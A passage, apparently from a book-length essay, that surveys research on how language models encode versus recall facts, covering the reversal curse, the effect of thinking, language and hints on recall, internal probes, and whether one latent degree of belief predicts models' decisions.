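The two rows of the cyclist's table give opposite answers to the question of how to make a bicycle turn right. The model's row for adding would contain information about numbers, such as that the total is near 92 and ends in 5. Nothing on that row contradicts 6 + 9 = 15. The row also doesn't need to contain the information that the model adds by combining a rough total with a last digit, because a system can use a method without representing that it does so. Similarly, someone who remembers that 7 × 8 is 56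 may say, when asked how she got it, that she added 7 to 49. The model's explanation therefore looks like a false report about its own workings rather than a conflict, like the cyclist's, between two pieces of information about the same thing.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the false report to how the model learned. It learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, most of which presumably describe the method taught in school. Its ability to add developed separately, as training adjusted its internal connections until the answers came out right. Nothing in this process forces the model's explanation to match the method it uses.

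A single false explanation doesn't show that the model can't access its method under any condition. Lucille couldn't name the youngest von Trapp child, but she recognised "Gretl" as soon as someone suggested it. Researchers could test the model the same way by asking whether it had started from a rough total. Since a model might agree to any plausible suggestion, they would also have to suggest methods it hadn't used, as one might suggest "Heidi" to Lucille, and see whether it rejected them.

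## The band at the Boardwalk club: facts a language model stores but cannot recall

The model that added 36 and 59 got the sum right but described its method incorrectly. A model can also get the same fact right or wrong depending on how somebody asks about it. If you ask a language model where Oasis played their first gig, it may correctly name the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester. If you ask it which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk, it may name the wrong band.

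Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* to separate two explanations for a wrong answer. The model may never have stored the fact, which they call a failure of encoding, or it may have stored the fact but be unable to produce it in reply to this question, which they call a failure of recall. An ordinary test counts both as errors without distinguishing them.

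A language model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters, with no list of facts that anyone could check to find out which explanation is right. During training, a program adjusts the parameters to make the model better at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Researchers often describe some of the model's layers as a memory of keys and values. Each key matches a pattern in the text so far, and its value makes certain continuations more likely. The words "Oasis played their first gig at" might match a key whose value favours "the Boardwalk". That doesn't mean "the Boardwalk" matches a key whose value favours "Oasis", just as an ordinary phone book doesn't let you look people up by number.

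### The reversal curse

In 2023, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, tested whether models that learn a fact in one direction can use it in the other. They invented celebrities, so that no model could have read about them before, and trained GPT-3 further on short statements such as that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time". In one set of 30 facts the name always came first, and in another the description did. GPT-3 saw each fact in 30 different wordings. It also saw a third set of facts in both orders, which might have taught it that such statements can be turned round. The largest version of GPT-3 answered this proportion of new questions correctly:

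| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The near-zero scores could have hidden some partial learning, so Berglund and colleagues also checked the probability the model assigned to the right name when given the description. It was no higher than for a random name from the same set. They concluded that the model had not learned the reverse fact at all. GPT-4 could easily reverse a statement that was in its prompt, so the problem wasn't a general inability to reason. They added that language models learn to predict what people would write, so a model might in principle have inferred the reverse fact without giving it as an answer.

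They found a similar pattern with real people. GPT-4 could name a famous person's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent's name, it could name the famous child only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't name her son. Similarly, Jack could recall his neighbour's apartment from her name but not her name from her apartment. The GPT-4 result is weaker evidence than the result with invented celebrities, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4 was trained on.

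A later mathematical result supports the original conclusion, at least for a very simple model. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) considers a model in which one block of weights links names to descriptions and another links descriptions to names. It proves that training on facts only from name to description leaves the second block at zero, so the model has no reverse fact to recall.

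### Ten questions about each fact

Calderon and colleagues doubt that this explains most of the errors that large models make. To check, they built a test from 2,150 facts in Wikipedia, which nearly every developer is likely to have used for training. Each fact connects two things, one of which appears earlier in the article, and the test has ten questions about each fact. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again.

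| Questions | What the model has to do | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Two with the article's text | Continue the article from just before Paterson's name, or read the same text and answer a question about the bassist | Encoding |
| Two direct questions | Name the bassist, given the band | Knowledge |
| Two reverse questions | Name the band, given the bassist | Knowledge |
| Four multiple-choice questions | Pick the answer to a direct or reverse question from four options | Recognition |

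The two direct questions differ only in wording, as do the two reverse ones. Each of 13 models answered every question eight times with thinking and eight times without. "Thinking" here means text that a model generates for itself before it answers. Another model then graded more than four million answers. If c of the gradable answers to a question q are correct and i are incorrect, the model's grade on it is

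g(q) = c / (c + i)

and the model passes if the grade is above 0.5. A model encodes a fact if it passes at least one of the two encoding questions. It knows the fact if it passes all four knowledge questions.

Calderon and colleagues set these different standards on purpose. If a model can finish the sentence when given the text that leads up to it in the article, the fact must be stored somewhere, so one success is enough. A failure proves less, because a model that has learned to chat may continue the article in some other sensible way. But someone who knows a fact should be able to produce it however the question is worded and whichever part of the fact it starts from. The researchers also turn thinking off for the encoding questions, since a model that thinks might work out a fact it had never stored.

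In terms of access tables, a model encodes a fact if the fact appears in at least one of the rows for the encoding questions, and knows it if the fact appears in every row for the knowledge questions. Elga and Rayo found that neither "at least one row" nor "every row" works as a definition of belief. Calderon and colleagues don't have to choose between them, because they use the first to define "encodes" and the second to define "knows".

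### Five profiles

Each fact then has one of five profiles for each model. These are the results for two of the best models in the study and for Gemma 3 27B, a smaller model whose parameters Google has published:

| Profile | Encoded? | Known? | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes, without thinking | 72.2% | 61.6% | 36.2% |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 14.9% | 21.5% | 8.6% |
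| Recall failure | Yes | No | 10.9% | 12.2% | 31.6% |
| Encoding failure | No | No | 1.6% | 4.0% | 23.1% |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% |

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models had encoded between 95% and 98% of the facts. But without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall about 26% of all the facts despite having encoded them, and GPT-5 failed to recall about 34%. With thinking, Gemini 3 Pro recalled 58% of those facts and GPT-5 recalled 64%. Across all the models trained to think, the figure was between 40% and 65%.

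Larger models differed from smaller ones mainly in how many facts they had stored. Encoding failures fell from 85% of facts in the smallest Gemma 3 model (one billion parameters) to 23% in the 27-billion-parameter model. Recall failures rose from 13% to 32% between the same two models, because the larger one couldn't produce many of the extra facts it had stored when asked about them.

Gemini 3 Pro also failed to recall many obscure facts that it had encoded. It had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. Among the facts it had encoded, it recalled 84.6% of the popular ones without thinking but only 63.3% of the obscure ones. Researchers had usually attributed mistakes about obscure facts to models not having encoded them.

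Developers have released several generations of stronger models since February 2026, and their proportions may differ. Later studies, including one from November 2026 that tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in many languages, have found that recall still depends on how someone asks.

### Recognising a band you can't name

Nearly every model found the reverse questions harder than the direct ones. Without thinking, GPT-5 correctly answered the direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded and the reverse questions for 74%. The reverse questions were no harder when the models could choose from four options. Nine of the 13 models then did better on the reverse questions, and the other four did about equally well on both.

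Calderon and colleagues infer that the models have learned the connection in both directions and that the reversal curse is a problem of recall. They reason that a model with no link from the Boardwalk to Oasis should struggle with the reverse question in any format.

However, a multiple-choice question contains the answer. A model that has stored only the link from Oasis to the Boardwalk can go through the options, recall where each band first played, and pick the one that matches. Jack could do the same with a list of four neighbours by recalling where each one lives. So the models' success shows that they have stored the fact in a form they can use when they see "Oasis", which the direct questions had already shown. It doesn't show that they have stored anything that leads from the club to the band.

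Evidence from inside the models supports this more cautious reading. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied training methods that overcome the reversal curse by hiding words in a statement and making the model fill them in. One method raised accuracy on reversed facts about invented celebrities to 86.4%, and another to 45%. When they changed the training so that the models never had to fill in the first name in a statement, both figures fell to zero. They then compared the models' internal states as the models recalled a fact in each direction. The two states were far apart, and a simple classifier couldn't distinguish the step from a fact to its reverse from steps between facts that were not reverses of each other. The models seemed to have learned the fact twice, once in each direction.

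The two accounts of the reversal curse may therefore describe different cases. Berglund and colleagues made sure GPT-3 saw each tested fact in only one direction, and it probably learned nothing about the other. A model trained on much of the internet has met many facts in both directions, though often more in one than in the other. When it fails a reverse question, it may have a reverse link too weak for the question to trigger, or no reverse link. The tests in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* count either case as a recall failure, because both encoding questions ask for the thing that comes later in the article.

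We can make an access table without deciding this. The one below covers the Oasis fact. Calderon and colleagues use this fact as an example but don't report how any particular model answered, so the last column gives the source of each entry.

| Elicitation condition | Information accessible under it | Source of the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Continues an article about Oasis that stops just before the club's name | Oasis first played at the Boardwalk | Illustrative |
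| Has the band, needs the club | Oasis first played at the Boardwalk | Their example |
| Has the club, needs the band | Nothing relevant | Their example |
| Has the club and a list of four bands | Oasis first played at the Boardwalk | Illustrative |
| Has the club, needs the band, can think first | Oasis first played at the Boardwalk | Illustrative |

The illustrative entries follow the general pattern in the results. For a real model, the last row might well be blank, because thinking fails to recover a large share of the facts.

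### How thinking helps

It is not obvious why thinking should help with a question like this, since there is nothing to work out. One suggestion is that it only makes a model's answers more varied, so one of the eight is more likely to be right by luck. Calderon and colleagues tested this by measuring how consistently models answered correctly, since more variety might raise the number of correct answers out of eight from zero to two, but not from two to seven. Thinking made correct answers more consistent in the models that developers had trained to think. In most of the Gemma 3 models, which the researchers had only prompted to think step by step, it made the models more likely to get a fact right at least once but less likely to get it right every time.

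*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on Gemini 2.5 Flash in which two other effects seem to matter more. The first is that generating more text gives the model more computation before it answers. Gekhman and colleagues replaced the model's thinking with the sentence "Let me think", repeated until it was as long as the original. This meaningless text raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. On the first set, adding more of it stopped helping after about 2,000 tokens.

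The second effect is that recalling related facts helps the model recall the right one. With thinking switched off, the model gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal. With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and correctly ended with Birendra. Gekhman and colleagues then switched thinking off again and gave the model the facts from its own list, leaving out the one that revealed the answer, and it named the tenth king correctly. When they gave it meaningless text of the same length instead, it named the seventh king. People do something similar when they run through the alphabet to remember a name.

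Generating related facts before answering can also lead a model to a wrong answer, because some of those facts may be false. When every fact generated in the reasoning was true, 71.1% of the final answers on one set of questions were correct, compared with 32.2% when at least one fact was false. Part of this difference arises because hard questions produce both false facts and wrong answers. But a smaller difference remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared different attempts at the same question.

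Reasoning models also don't make the best use of thinking to recall facts unless they are told to think step by step, an instruction they don't need for mathematics. Ma and Hewitt (2026) found this in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, and also found that further training could teach models to recall more. So "can think first" covers several conditions, and the results in its row may change with a short instruction.

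### Is an encoded fact stored, or just easier to reach?

The main difficulty for *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* is that its encoding test is also a way of eliciting the fact, and an unusually helpful one. Half of the passages are at least 100 words long, and each leads up to the missing fact. When a model fills the gap, we learn that it can access the fact when given that passage. Calling the fact "stored" adds the claim that the model has it all along, even when it answers the bare question wrongly. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that they define encoding by behaviour, since outsiders can't inspect most of the best models. But then their finding could be restated, without mentioning storage, as models answering more questions when they have a helpful passage.

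The different pass marks also widen the gap. Suppose a model had an 80% chance of passing any question, with or without a passage, and its results were independent across questions. It would pass at least one of the two encoding questions for 1 − 0.2² = 96% of the facts, but all four knowledge questions for only 0.8⁴ = 41%. It would appear to have a large recall problem even though the passages made no difference. Real results are not independent, so the effect must be smaller, but it isn't negligible. Without thinking, GPT-5 passed both direct questions for about 83% of the facts it had encoded and both reverse questions for 74%, but it passed all four for only about 65%. So for about three quarters of the encoded facts it failed to recall, it passed both questions in one direction.

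Passing an encoding test predicts which facts a model will recover by thinking, without the passage. This is a good reply to the first worry, that the passage only makes the question easy. The models trained to think recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly, and less than 20% of those they hadn't encoded. Some facts may be easier than others on every test, which would explain part of this difference. But we would expect such a difference if the passage brings out something that was already in the model.

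The passage might still help the model to guess. Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude facts that anyone could guess from the passage, and Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, tested this possibility more directly with a much smaller hint. They gave 16 models with published parameters only the first token of the right answer, much as someone might offer "Sal" to a person who can't remember the capital of Oregon. For answers longer than one token, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the models' errors on English questions.

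The hint carries information, because someone who learns that the host city of the 1900 Olympics begins with P may guess Paris. Sok and colleagues therefore compared each true hint with a false one, the beginning of a wrong answer of the same type, such as L for London, that the model had found about equally likely. If the models were only guessing, they should have continued both with the same confidence. The four models in this test continued the right beginning more confidently on 60% to 67% of the questions, compared with 50% expected by chance, so they had some information about the answer before they got the hint. But the advantage is modest, and the models changed their answers about as often after a false hint as after a true one, which suggests that guessing accounts for part of the improvement.

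### Reading the answer from inside the model

Researchers can avoid helpful passages and hints by looking at a model's internal states. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) did this with three fairly small models from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. For each of about 1,700 questions, they had the model generate 1,000 answers, and they added the correct answer if it was missing. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to judge from the model's internal state whether an answer was correct. They trained it on other questions so that it couldn't learn the tested facts itself.

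The researchers measured knowledge of a fact by pairing every right answer with every wrong one and counting how often the right one got the higher score. One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, which is a bus, although BMW makes an engine called the B58. The question had two right answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones, which made eight pairs. The right answer scored higher in three pairs when answers were scored by how likely Gemma was to generate them, in five when they were scored by how likely Gemma was to agree that they were true, and in all eight when they were scored by the probe.

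On average, the probe scored 40% higher than the best method that used only the models' outputs. The difference was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never generated it in 1,000 attempts.

This is the best evidence that a model can store something it doesn't say, because no article led up to the answer and no hint pointed to it. But the probe can't produce "Volvo Buses". A researcher has to supply the answer and then read the model's reaction, so this is a test of recognition, like asking Lucille about Gretl, and it informs the researcher rather than the model. If there is no condition under which the model can use the information the probe detects, that information doesn't belong on any row of the model's access table, which covers only what the model can act on.

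Whether we should say that such a model has the fact depends on our purpose. Someone who only wants to predict the model's answers can ignore the probe, but it matters to a developer who wants to improve the model, because a fact the model already stores may need only a better retrieval method. In the same study, using the probe to choose among the 1,000 answers raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32% if the models had always generated the correct answer at least once.

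### The same fact in another language

Changing the language of a question can also change whether a model recalls the answer. Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026), in *INCLUDE-2.0*, collected more than 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages, mostly from school, university and professional exams, and had GPT-5.5 translate each one into English. Some are about local knowledge that is rarely written down in English, such as traditional instruments or regional dishes. Others, about subjects like mathematics and physics, have the same answer everywhere. This is how three recent models did:

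| Model | Local knowledge, original language | Local knowledge, English | General knowledge, original language | General knowledge, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 75.2% | 63.3% | 81.1% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.5% | 63.4% | 78.7% | 76.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67.0% | 60.8% | 77.0% | 76.0% |

All three models did worse on the local questions in English, even though most models work best in English. Translation must explain some of the drop, since the models also lost a few points on general questions. Subtracting that loss from the loss on local questions leaves about five or six points for each model. This estimate is rough, because a local dish's name may give a clue in the original language but not in English. Still, it suggests that the models have some facts that they can use when the question is in Quechua or Hausa, say, but not when it is in English.

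Many smaller models instead did better in English. Llama 3.1 8B got 47% of all the questions right in English and 34.7% in the original languages, probably because it doesn't understand many of those languages well. An earlier test, *ECLeKTic* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025), used facts with a Wikipedia article in only one of 12 languages. Leading models could answer well in that language but struggled in the other 11. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) reports that approaching a fact through a language other than the one in the question can help, even when the fact is in Wikipedia in both.

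Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, offer an explanation that would cover reversed facts as well as foreign languages. They made artificial "languages" by giving every English token several different code numbers, so that the same text could appear in up to eight forms with no visible connection between them. To reach a particular level of accuracy, a small model that learned from all eight forms needed five times as much training as a model that learned from one, apparently because it learned much the same thing over and over. Such models quickly learned to translate between the forms when they had examples, but in most cases this didn't lead them to combine what they had learned. A combined solution did exist, since models that started with matching entries for the different forms found it without extra training. These models were tiny by current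 standards, so large models may combine much more, though the results from *INCLUDE-2.0* suggest that they still don't combine everything.

This is closer to Lewis's fragments than the access tables require. If a model has learned a fact separately in two languages, a correction in one may not carry over to the other, and the model could then give different answers to speakers of each.

### What a single score can say

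A model's accuracy on a set of questions tells us how often it will answer similar questions correctly under similar conditions. For many purposes that is enough. A music magazine that wants to let readers ask where bands first played needs a model that does well on direct questions in the magazine's own language, and it doesn't matter to the magazine whether the model's mistakes come from empty shelves or lost keys. (A single number can sometimes do more than this, as in the next section, where one belief inferred from a model's answers predicts many of its decisions.)

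The score doesn't show how to improve the model. Without thinking, GPT-5 mini scored 44% on the facts from Wikipedia and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 45%, but GPT-5 mini had failed to encode 17% of the facts and Gemini 2.5 Flash only 9%. A developer would have more reason to train GPT-5 mini on more text, and to work on Gemini 2.5 Flash's recall of the facts it already stores. Both scores rise by about 20 points or more with thinking, so we can't state how much knowledge each model has without specifying whether it is allowed to think.

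A low score is also poor evidence that a model lacks a piece of information. Suppose a developer wants to be sure that a model can't reveal someone's home address, and finds that it always gets the address wrong when given the person's name. The model could still reveal the address if a user starts from the street, supplies the first few letters, asks in another language or lets the model think for longer. To rule this out, the developer would have to show that the address is missing from every row of the table, and each new way of asking adds another row to check.

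## Sixteen questions about one case: when a single belief predicts what a language model does

If we could predict most of a model's answers from a few of the others, we wouldn't need to check every row of its access table. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether this is possible by trying to predict nine models' decisions about a case from one number, which they interpret as a degree of belief. This worked well for the most capable models. This result is the best evidence so far that we can sometimes predict what a system will do without specifying which information it can use under which conditions.

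### One number for each case

The study has 500 cases in each of three areas. In the first, a model reads a patient's profile and judges whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In the second, it reads part of a game of Werewolf, in which players with secret roles try to identify the werewolves, and judges whether a particular player is a werewolf. In the third, it reads the materials of a survey experiment and judges whether people who saw version A gave higher answers on average than people who saw version B.

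Each model answered 16 questions about every case:

| Type of question | Number | Example for a patient |
|---|---|---|
| Report | 3 | State the probability of kidney disease, pick a range for it, or pick a phrase such as "somewhat likely" |
| Plain decision | 1 | Recommend screening or not |
| Decision with a threshold | 4 | Screen if the probability is at least 20% |
| Bet | 4 | Win 4 points if the patient has the disease, lose 1 point if not |
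| Decision with costs | 4 | Failing to screen a sick patient costs 4 times as much as screening a healthy one |

In these examples, the threshold, the bet and the costs all set the same cut-off, a 20% probability of disease. The bet breaks even at that probability, since 0.2 × 4 − 0.8 × 1 = 0, and the costs balance there too. A model that has one degree of belief and follows its instructions should therefore make the same choice under all three framings. The other versions have cut-offs of 5%, 10% and 33.3%.

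For each case, Smolin and Wilder infer a number z between 0 and 1, which stands for the model's degree of belief that the answer is yes. They call it latent because they can't observe it directly. They treat the probability that a model states as a noisy reading of z, and they assume that each yes-or-no decision depends on z in this way:

logit Pr(a = 1 | z) = α + β logit(z)

Here a = 1 means the model chooses "yes", for instance by recommending screening, and Pr(a = 1 | z) is the probability that it does so if its degree of belief is z. The logit of a probability p is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 when p is 50% and negative when p is lower. α sets how readily the model chooses "yes" in this kind of decision. β, which must be positive, sets how sharply its choices depend on z. In the main test, Smolin and Wilder estimate a separate α and β for each of the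 13 decisions from one set of cases, then use them on new cases.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that α is 2.8 and β is 2 for the decision with a 20% threshold. A model's three reports about a patient suggest that z is 0.3, which has a logit of about −0.85. The right-hand side is then 2.8 − 1.7 = 1.1, so the predicted probability that the model recommends screening is 75%. For a patient with a z of 0.1, it is 17%. The model is equally likely to recommend screening or not when z is about 0.2, which matches the threshold, so it is following the instruction, with some noise.

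Smolin and Wilder predicted the 13 decisions from the three reports, and the reports from the decisions. They measured success mainly by concordance. For each question, they took pairs of cases that the model had answered differently and counted how often their predictions put the two in the right order. Guessing gives 0.5. For the most capable models, concordance was between about 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Both were much lower for weaker models.

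They also tried giving each case two latent numbers, which should have helped if models reported one belief and acted on another, but the predictions hardly improved. For the best models, even the stated probability alone had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers together. For example, if the other answers gave a concordance of 0.90, which is 0.40 better than guessing, the stated probability would give at least 0.86.

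We would expect these results from an agent whose access table has only one row. Its credence that a patient is ill would be the same in all 16 questions, and its choices would differ only because the stakes do.

### A prompt that contains the whole case

Every prompt in the study repeats the full profile, transcript or survey materials and asks the model to reason before it answers. The model needs some general knowledge, such as which conditions damage the kidneys, but it doesn't have to recall anything about the patient. The information stays the same from one question to the next and only the form of the answer changes, whereas the models that couldn't get from the Boardwalk to Oasis had different information in front of them for different questions.

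The study therefore shows that capable models can use the same information for many kinds of decision once they have it in front of them. Elga and Rayo can accept this, because they treat the one-row table as a special case. To test access, researchers could use facts that a model has stored but can't always recall. They might infer z from questions that give the band and ask for the club, then try to predict the model's bets on questions that give only the club.

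But the result isn't trivial, because models don't always use what is in a prompt. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*, gave ten open-weight models 1,000 statements, half of them false, in prompts of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The right answer is yes whether or not X is true. With "believe", accuracy was 28 percentage points higher for true statements than for false ones. The gap grew to 50 points with "vaguely remember" and reversed with "seriously doubt", where accuracy was 14 points higher for false statements.

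The models often checked whether X was true instead of answering the question. With instructions not to do this, their accuracy on false statements rose from 48.3% to 80.7% for "believe" and three similar expressions. A model may therefore perform a different task from the one the researcher intended, so the researcher's description of an elicitation condition can be wrong. The results don't show that a model's own beliefs change with the wording, because the questions are about the user's beliefs.

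### Sixteen ways of using one belief

Smolin and Wilder need to know both z and how the model uses it in each kind of decision to predict behaviour, because each decision in the main test has its own α and β. Suppose that a model recommends screening when z is above about 0.2 but takes the equivalent bet only when z is above about 0.4. With β still at 2, an α of about 0.8 for the bet fits this pattern. For the patient with a z of 0.3, the model would have a 75% chance of recommending screening but only a 29% chance of taking the bet, although the two choices should be the same.

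We could also describe this model as having two credences and one cut-off. Its credence in the disease would be 0.30 when it decides about screening and 0.14 when it decides about the bet, with a cut-off of about 0.2 for both. The two descriptions predict the same choices. A good fit in the main test therefore can't rule out an access table with two rows, as long as the credences on the two rows rise and fall together from patient to patient.

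Smolin and Wilder found this kind of inconsistency in the weaker models, which often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision in other terms. They suggest that such a model still has a degree of belief, but doesn't hold it as a probability that it can apply to whatever rule it is given. They add that the reluctance to bet might simply be risk aversion.

Their tests on unseen framings deal with most of this problem for the strongest models. In these tests, the 12 decisions with thresholds, bets or costs have to share a single α and β:

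logit Pr(a = 1 | z) = α + β [logit(z) − logit(τ)]

τ is the cut-off that the prompt implies, such as 20%. Smolin and Wilder estimated α and β from two of the framings and predicted decisions in the third. They also estimated them from two of the areas, such as kidney disease and Werewolf, and predicted decisions in the other. Finally, they did both at once. For the most capable models, the predictions put cases in nearly the right order every time and accounted for roughly 60% to 80% of the variation in the decisions.

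The share of variation that the predictions explain is the more useful figure here, because it falls when a model uses the wrong cut-off, such as needing a z of 0.4 for a bet with a 20% cut-off. The order could still be right, since a model that was equally reluctant to accept every bet would still accept bets on the patients it thought most likely to be ill. The strongest models came closest to the cut-offs in their instructions, so there is little reason to give them a separate credence for each framing. For weaker models, the predictions got much worse when the decisions had to share α and β. Neither kind of test affects the point about recall, because the new prompts also contained the whole case.

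### Betting against a stated belief

Other studies have found that models can act against the beliefs they report. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked seven models for the probability of future events, using questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They then showed the models the market's odds and asked them to bet in line with their beliefs. Each model bet on the side favoured by its own probability at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet on the other side more than half the time. Most of the models did bet in line with their beliefs in a warm-up with a fair coin, so they seem to have understood how to bet.

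Treating the market's odds as evidence would not be enough to explain these bets. Suppose the model gives an event a probability of 60% and then sees that the market gives it 40%. If the model moves halfway towards the market, its new probability is 50%, which is still higher than the market's, so it should still bet on the event, but bet less.

Pal and colleagues asked for the bets under two rules for valuing money, and the models nearly always chose the same side under both, so the bets weren't random either. An access table with one row for stating probabilities and another for betting would describe this pattern better than a single credence. It would resemble the table for Ann, the witness with two conflicting views of a criminal's beard.

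The models in this study, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are much older than the best ones Smolin and Wilder tested. The study's prompts also contained only a question about the future, so the models had to think of the relevant considerations themselves each time. Either difference could explain why a single belief predicted behaviour so much worse.

Models can also fail to act sensibly on a belief that they report well. According to *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models' stated confidence is informative, but they keep answering questions when the penalty for mistakes is high. For example, a model that is 60% confident should decline to answer if a correct answer wins 1 point and a wrong one loses 10, because the expected score is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4. A theorist can explain this without a second belief by supposing that the model is too ready to answer,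 and an α for that decision would capture the same thing. In a related experiment, Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models state their confidence in an answer and then decide whether to give it to a user. Their confidence predicted that decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right.

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for information that affects a model's decisions but is missing from its reports. They gave four models descriptions of patients in four medical tasks. In one conversation, a model stated the probability that the patient had a condition, and in another it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or declined to decide. Suppose a model states 30% for each of a hundred patients but diagnoses the condition in only some of them. If those patients have the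 condition more often than the rest, the model's decisions reflect something about the patients that its stated probabilities don't.

Yamin and colleagues found that the decision contained information about who was ill that the stated probability did not, in all 16 combinations of model and task. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting who was ill by an average of about 5% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, and 15% for Llama 4 Scout, though the figures varied widely between tasks. The decisions were still sensibly related to the stated probabilities in most cases. Only one combination had decisions that clearly failed to move in a consistent direction as the stated probability rose.

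A stated probability and a diagnosis may both be noisy readings of one latent belief, so this doesn't mean that a model has one belief for reporting and another for diagnosing. Smolin and Wilder take this view, and Wilder is an author of both papers. The diagnosis can still add information, just as a second thermometer does when each thermometer is off by a random amount. When Smolin and Wilder inferred z from all 16 answers instead of one, the decisions of the most capable models contained little further information about who was ill.

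### The same estimate with a different future

Smolin and Wilder's models never had to revise a belief. Two people can be equally confident that the next toss of a coin will land heads and still respond differently to new tosses. Suppose that they start out with no idea how biased the coin is, and that one then sees 32 heads in 64 tosses and the other sees 4 heads in 8. Both should give heads a probability of 50%. If the next 16 tosses include 12 heads, the first should raise this to 55% and the second to 65%. (An ideal observer who has seen k heads in n tosses gives heads a probability of (k + 1) / (n + 2).)

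In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models keep track of this difference. They gave models the results of 64 tosses, either as a full list or as a summary such as "32 heads and 32 tails", and selected lists and summaries that led to almost the same estimate. Then they added 16 new tosses. Since the list and the summary contain the same evidence about the coin, the estimates should have remained almost equal. In four of the six models in this comparison, the estimate moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after the summary as after the list. In another, it moved 2.5 times as far after the list as after the summary.

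Li and colleagues also measured the weight of an old belief, counted in new tosses. For an ideal observer, a belief based on 64 tosses has the same weight as 64 new ones. Across nine models with 8 to 397 billion parameters, its weight ranged from 20 to 53 tosses when the evidence was a list and from 9 to 151 when it was a summary. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest.

The way Li and colleagues asked about the coin also affected which evidence the smaller models used. The table shows how closely two of Llama 3.1 8B's answers followed different kinds of evidence, where 1 means that the answer moved fully with the evidence and 0 means that it didn't move at all:

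| Elicitation condition | Follows a list of 64 tosses | Follows a source's report of the probability of heads |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts the next toss | 0.74 | 0.01 |
| Estimates the number of heads in the next 100 tosses | 0.02 | 0.5 or more |

This is limited access in Elga and Rayo's sense, even though all the evidence is in the prompt. The model uses the list for one question and the report for the other, so we can't predict both answers from one degree of belief. Li and colleagues make the same point about Smolin and Wilder's result when they say that the smaller models have at best one degree of belief for each way of asking.

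These models answered without reasoning first. When three of the larger ones reasoned before answering, they wrote down the counts and added the new tosses, and 64 old tosses were then worth between 58 and 67 in either form. Li and colleagues conclude that a model recounts its evidence from the text each time it answers, rather than keeping a running count. Written reasoning puts the count into the text. This resembles Watson working through Moriarty's contradiction one part at a time, except that what the model works out stays in the text.

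All of Smolin and Wilder's prompts asked for reasoning, so the single belief they found in the models may partly be a product of that reasoning. The same models might need more than one number if they had to answer immediately. Recent models also differ when researchers can see only their replies. GPT-6 Sol gave a summary 0.55 to 0.73 times as much weight as the list, while Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both about the right weight.

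### Is a useful number a belief?

Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman defend interpretationism as a way of ascribing beliefs to language models. In the version that Smolin and Wilder quote, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them. If that is right, z's success is a direct reason to say that capable models have beliefs, at least about the patients and players in these tests.

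Predicting a system's behaviour can't be enough to show that it has beliefs, since we can predict a pendulum perfectly without attributing beliefs to it. Wilder accepts this in *do llms have beliefs* and requires that the prediction use an interpretable process, such as treating the system as at least somewhat rational. Smolin and Wilder build part of this requirement into their equation by making a higher z always raise the probability of a "yes". They leave open whether z is really a belief, and say that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that it is.

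Other philosophers also want to know what is happening inside the system. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *does chatgpt have a mind?*, consider a model's internal representations as well as its dispositions to act. Daniel Herrmann and Ben Levinstein have proposed four standards that an internal state should meet to count as representing a model's beliefs:

- Accuracy: it is generally right about things that the model is in a position to know.
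- Coherence: the beliefs it represents fit together logically.
- Uniformity: it works in the same way across different subjects.
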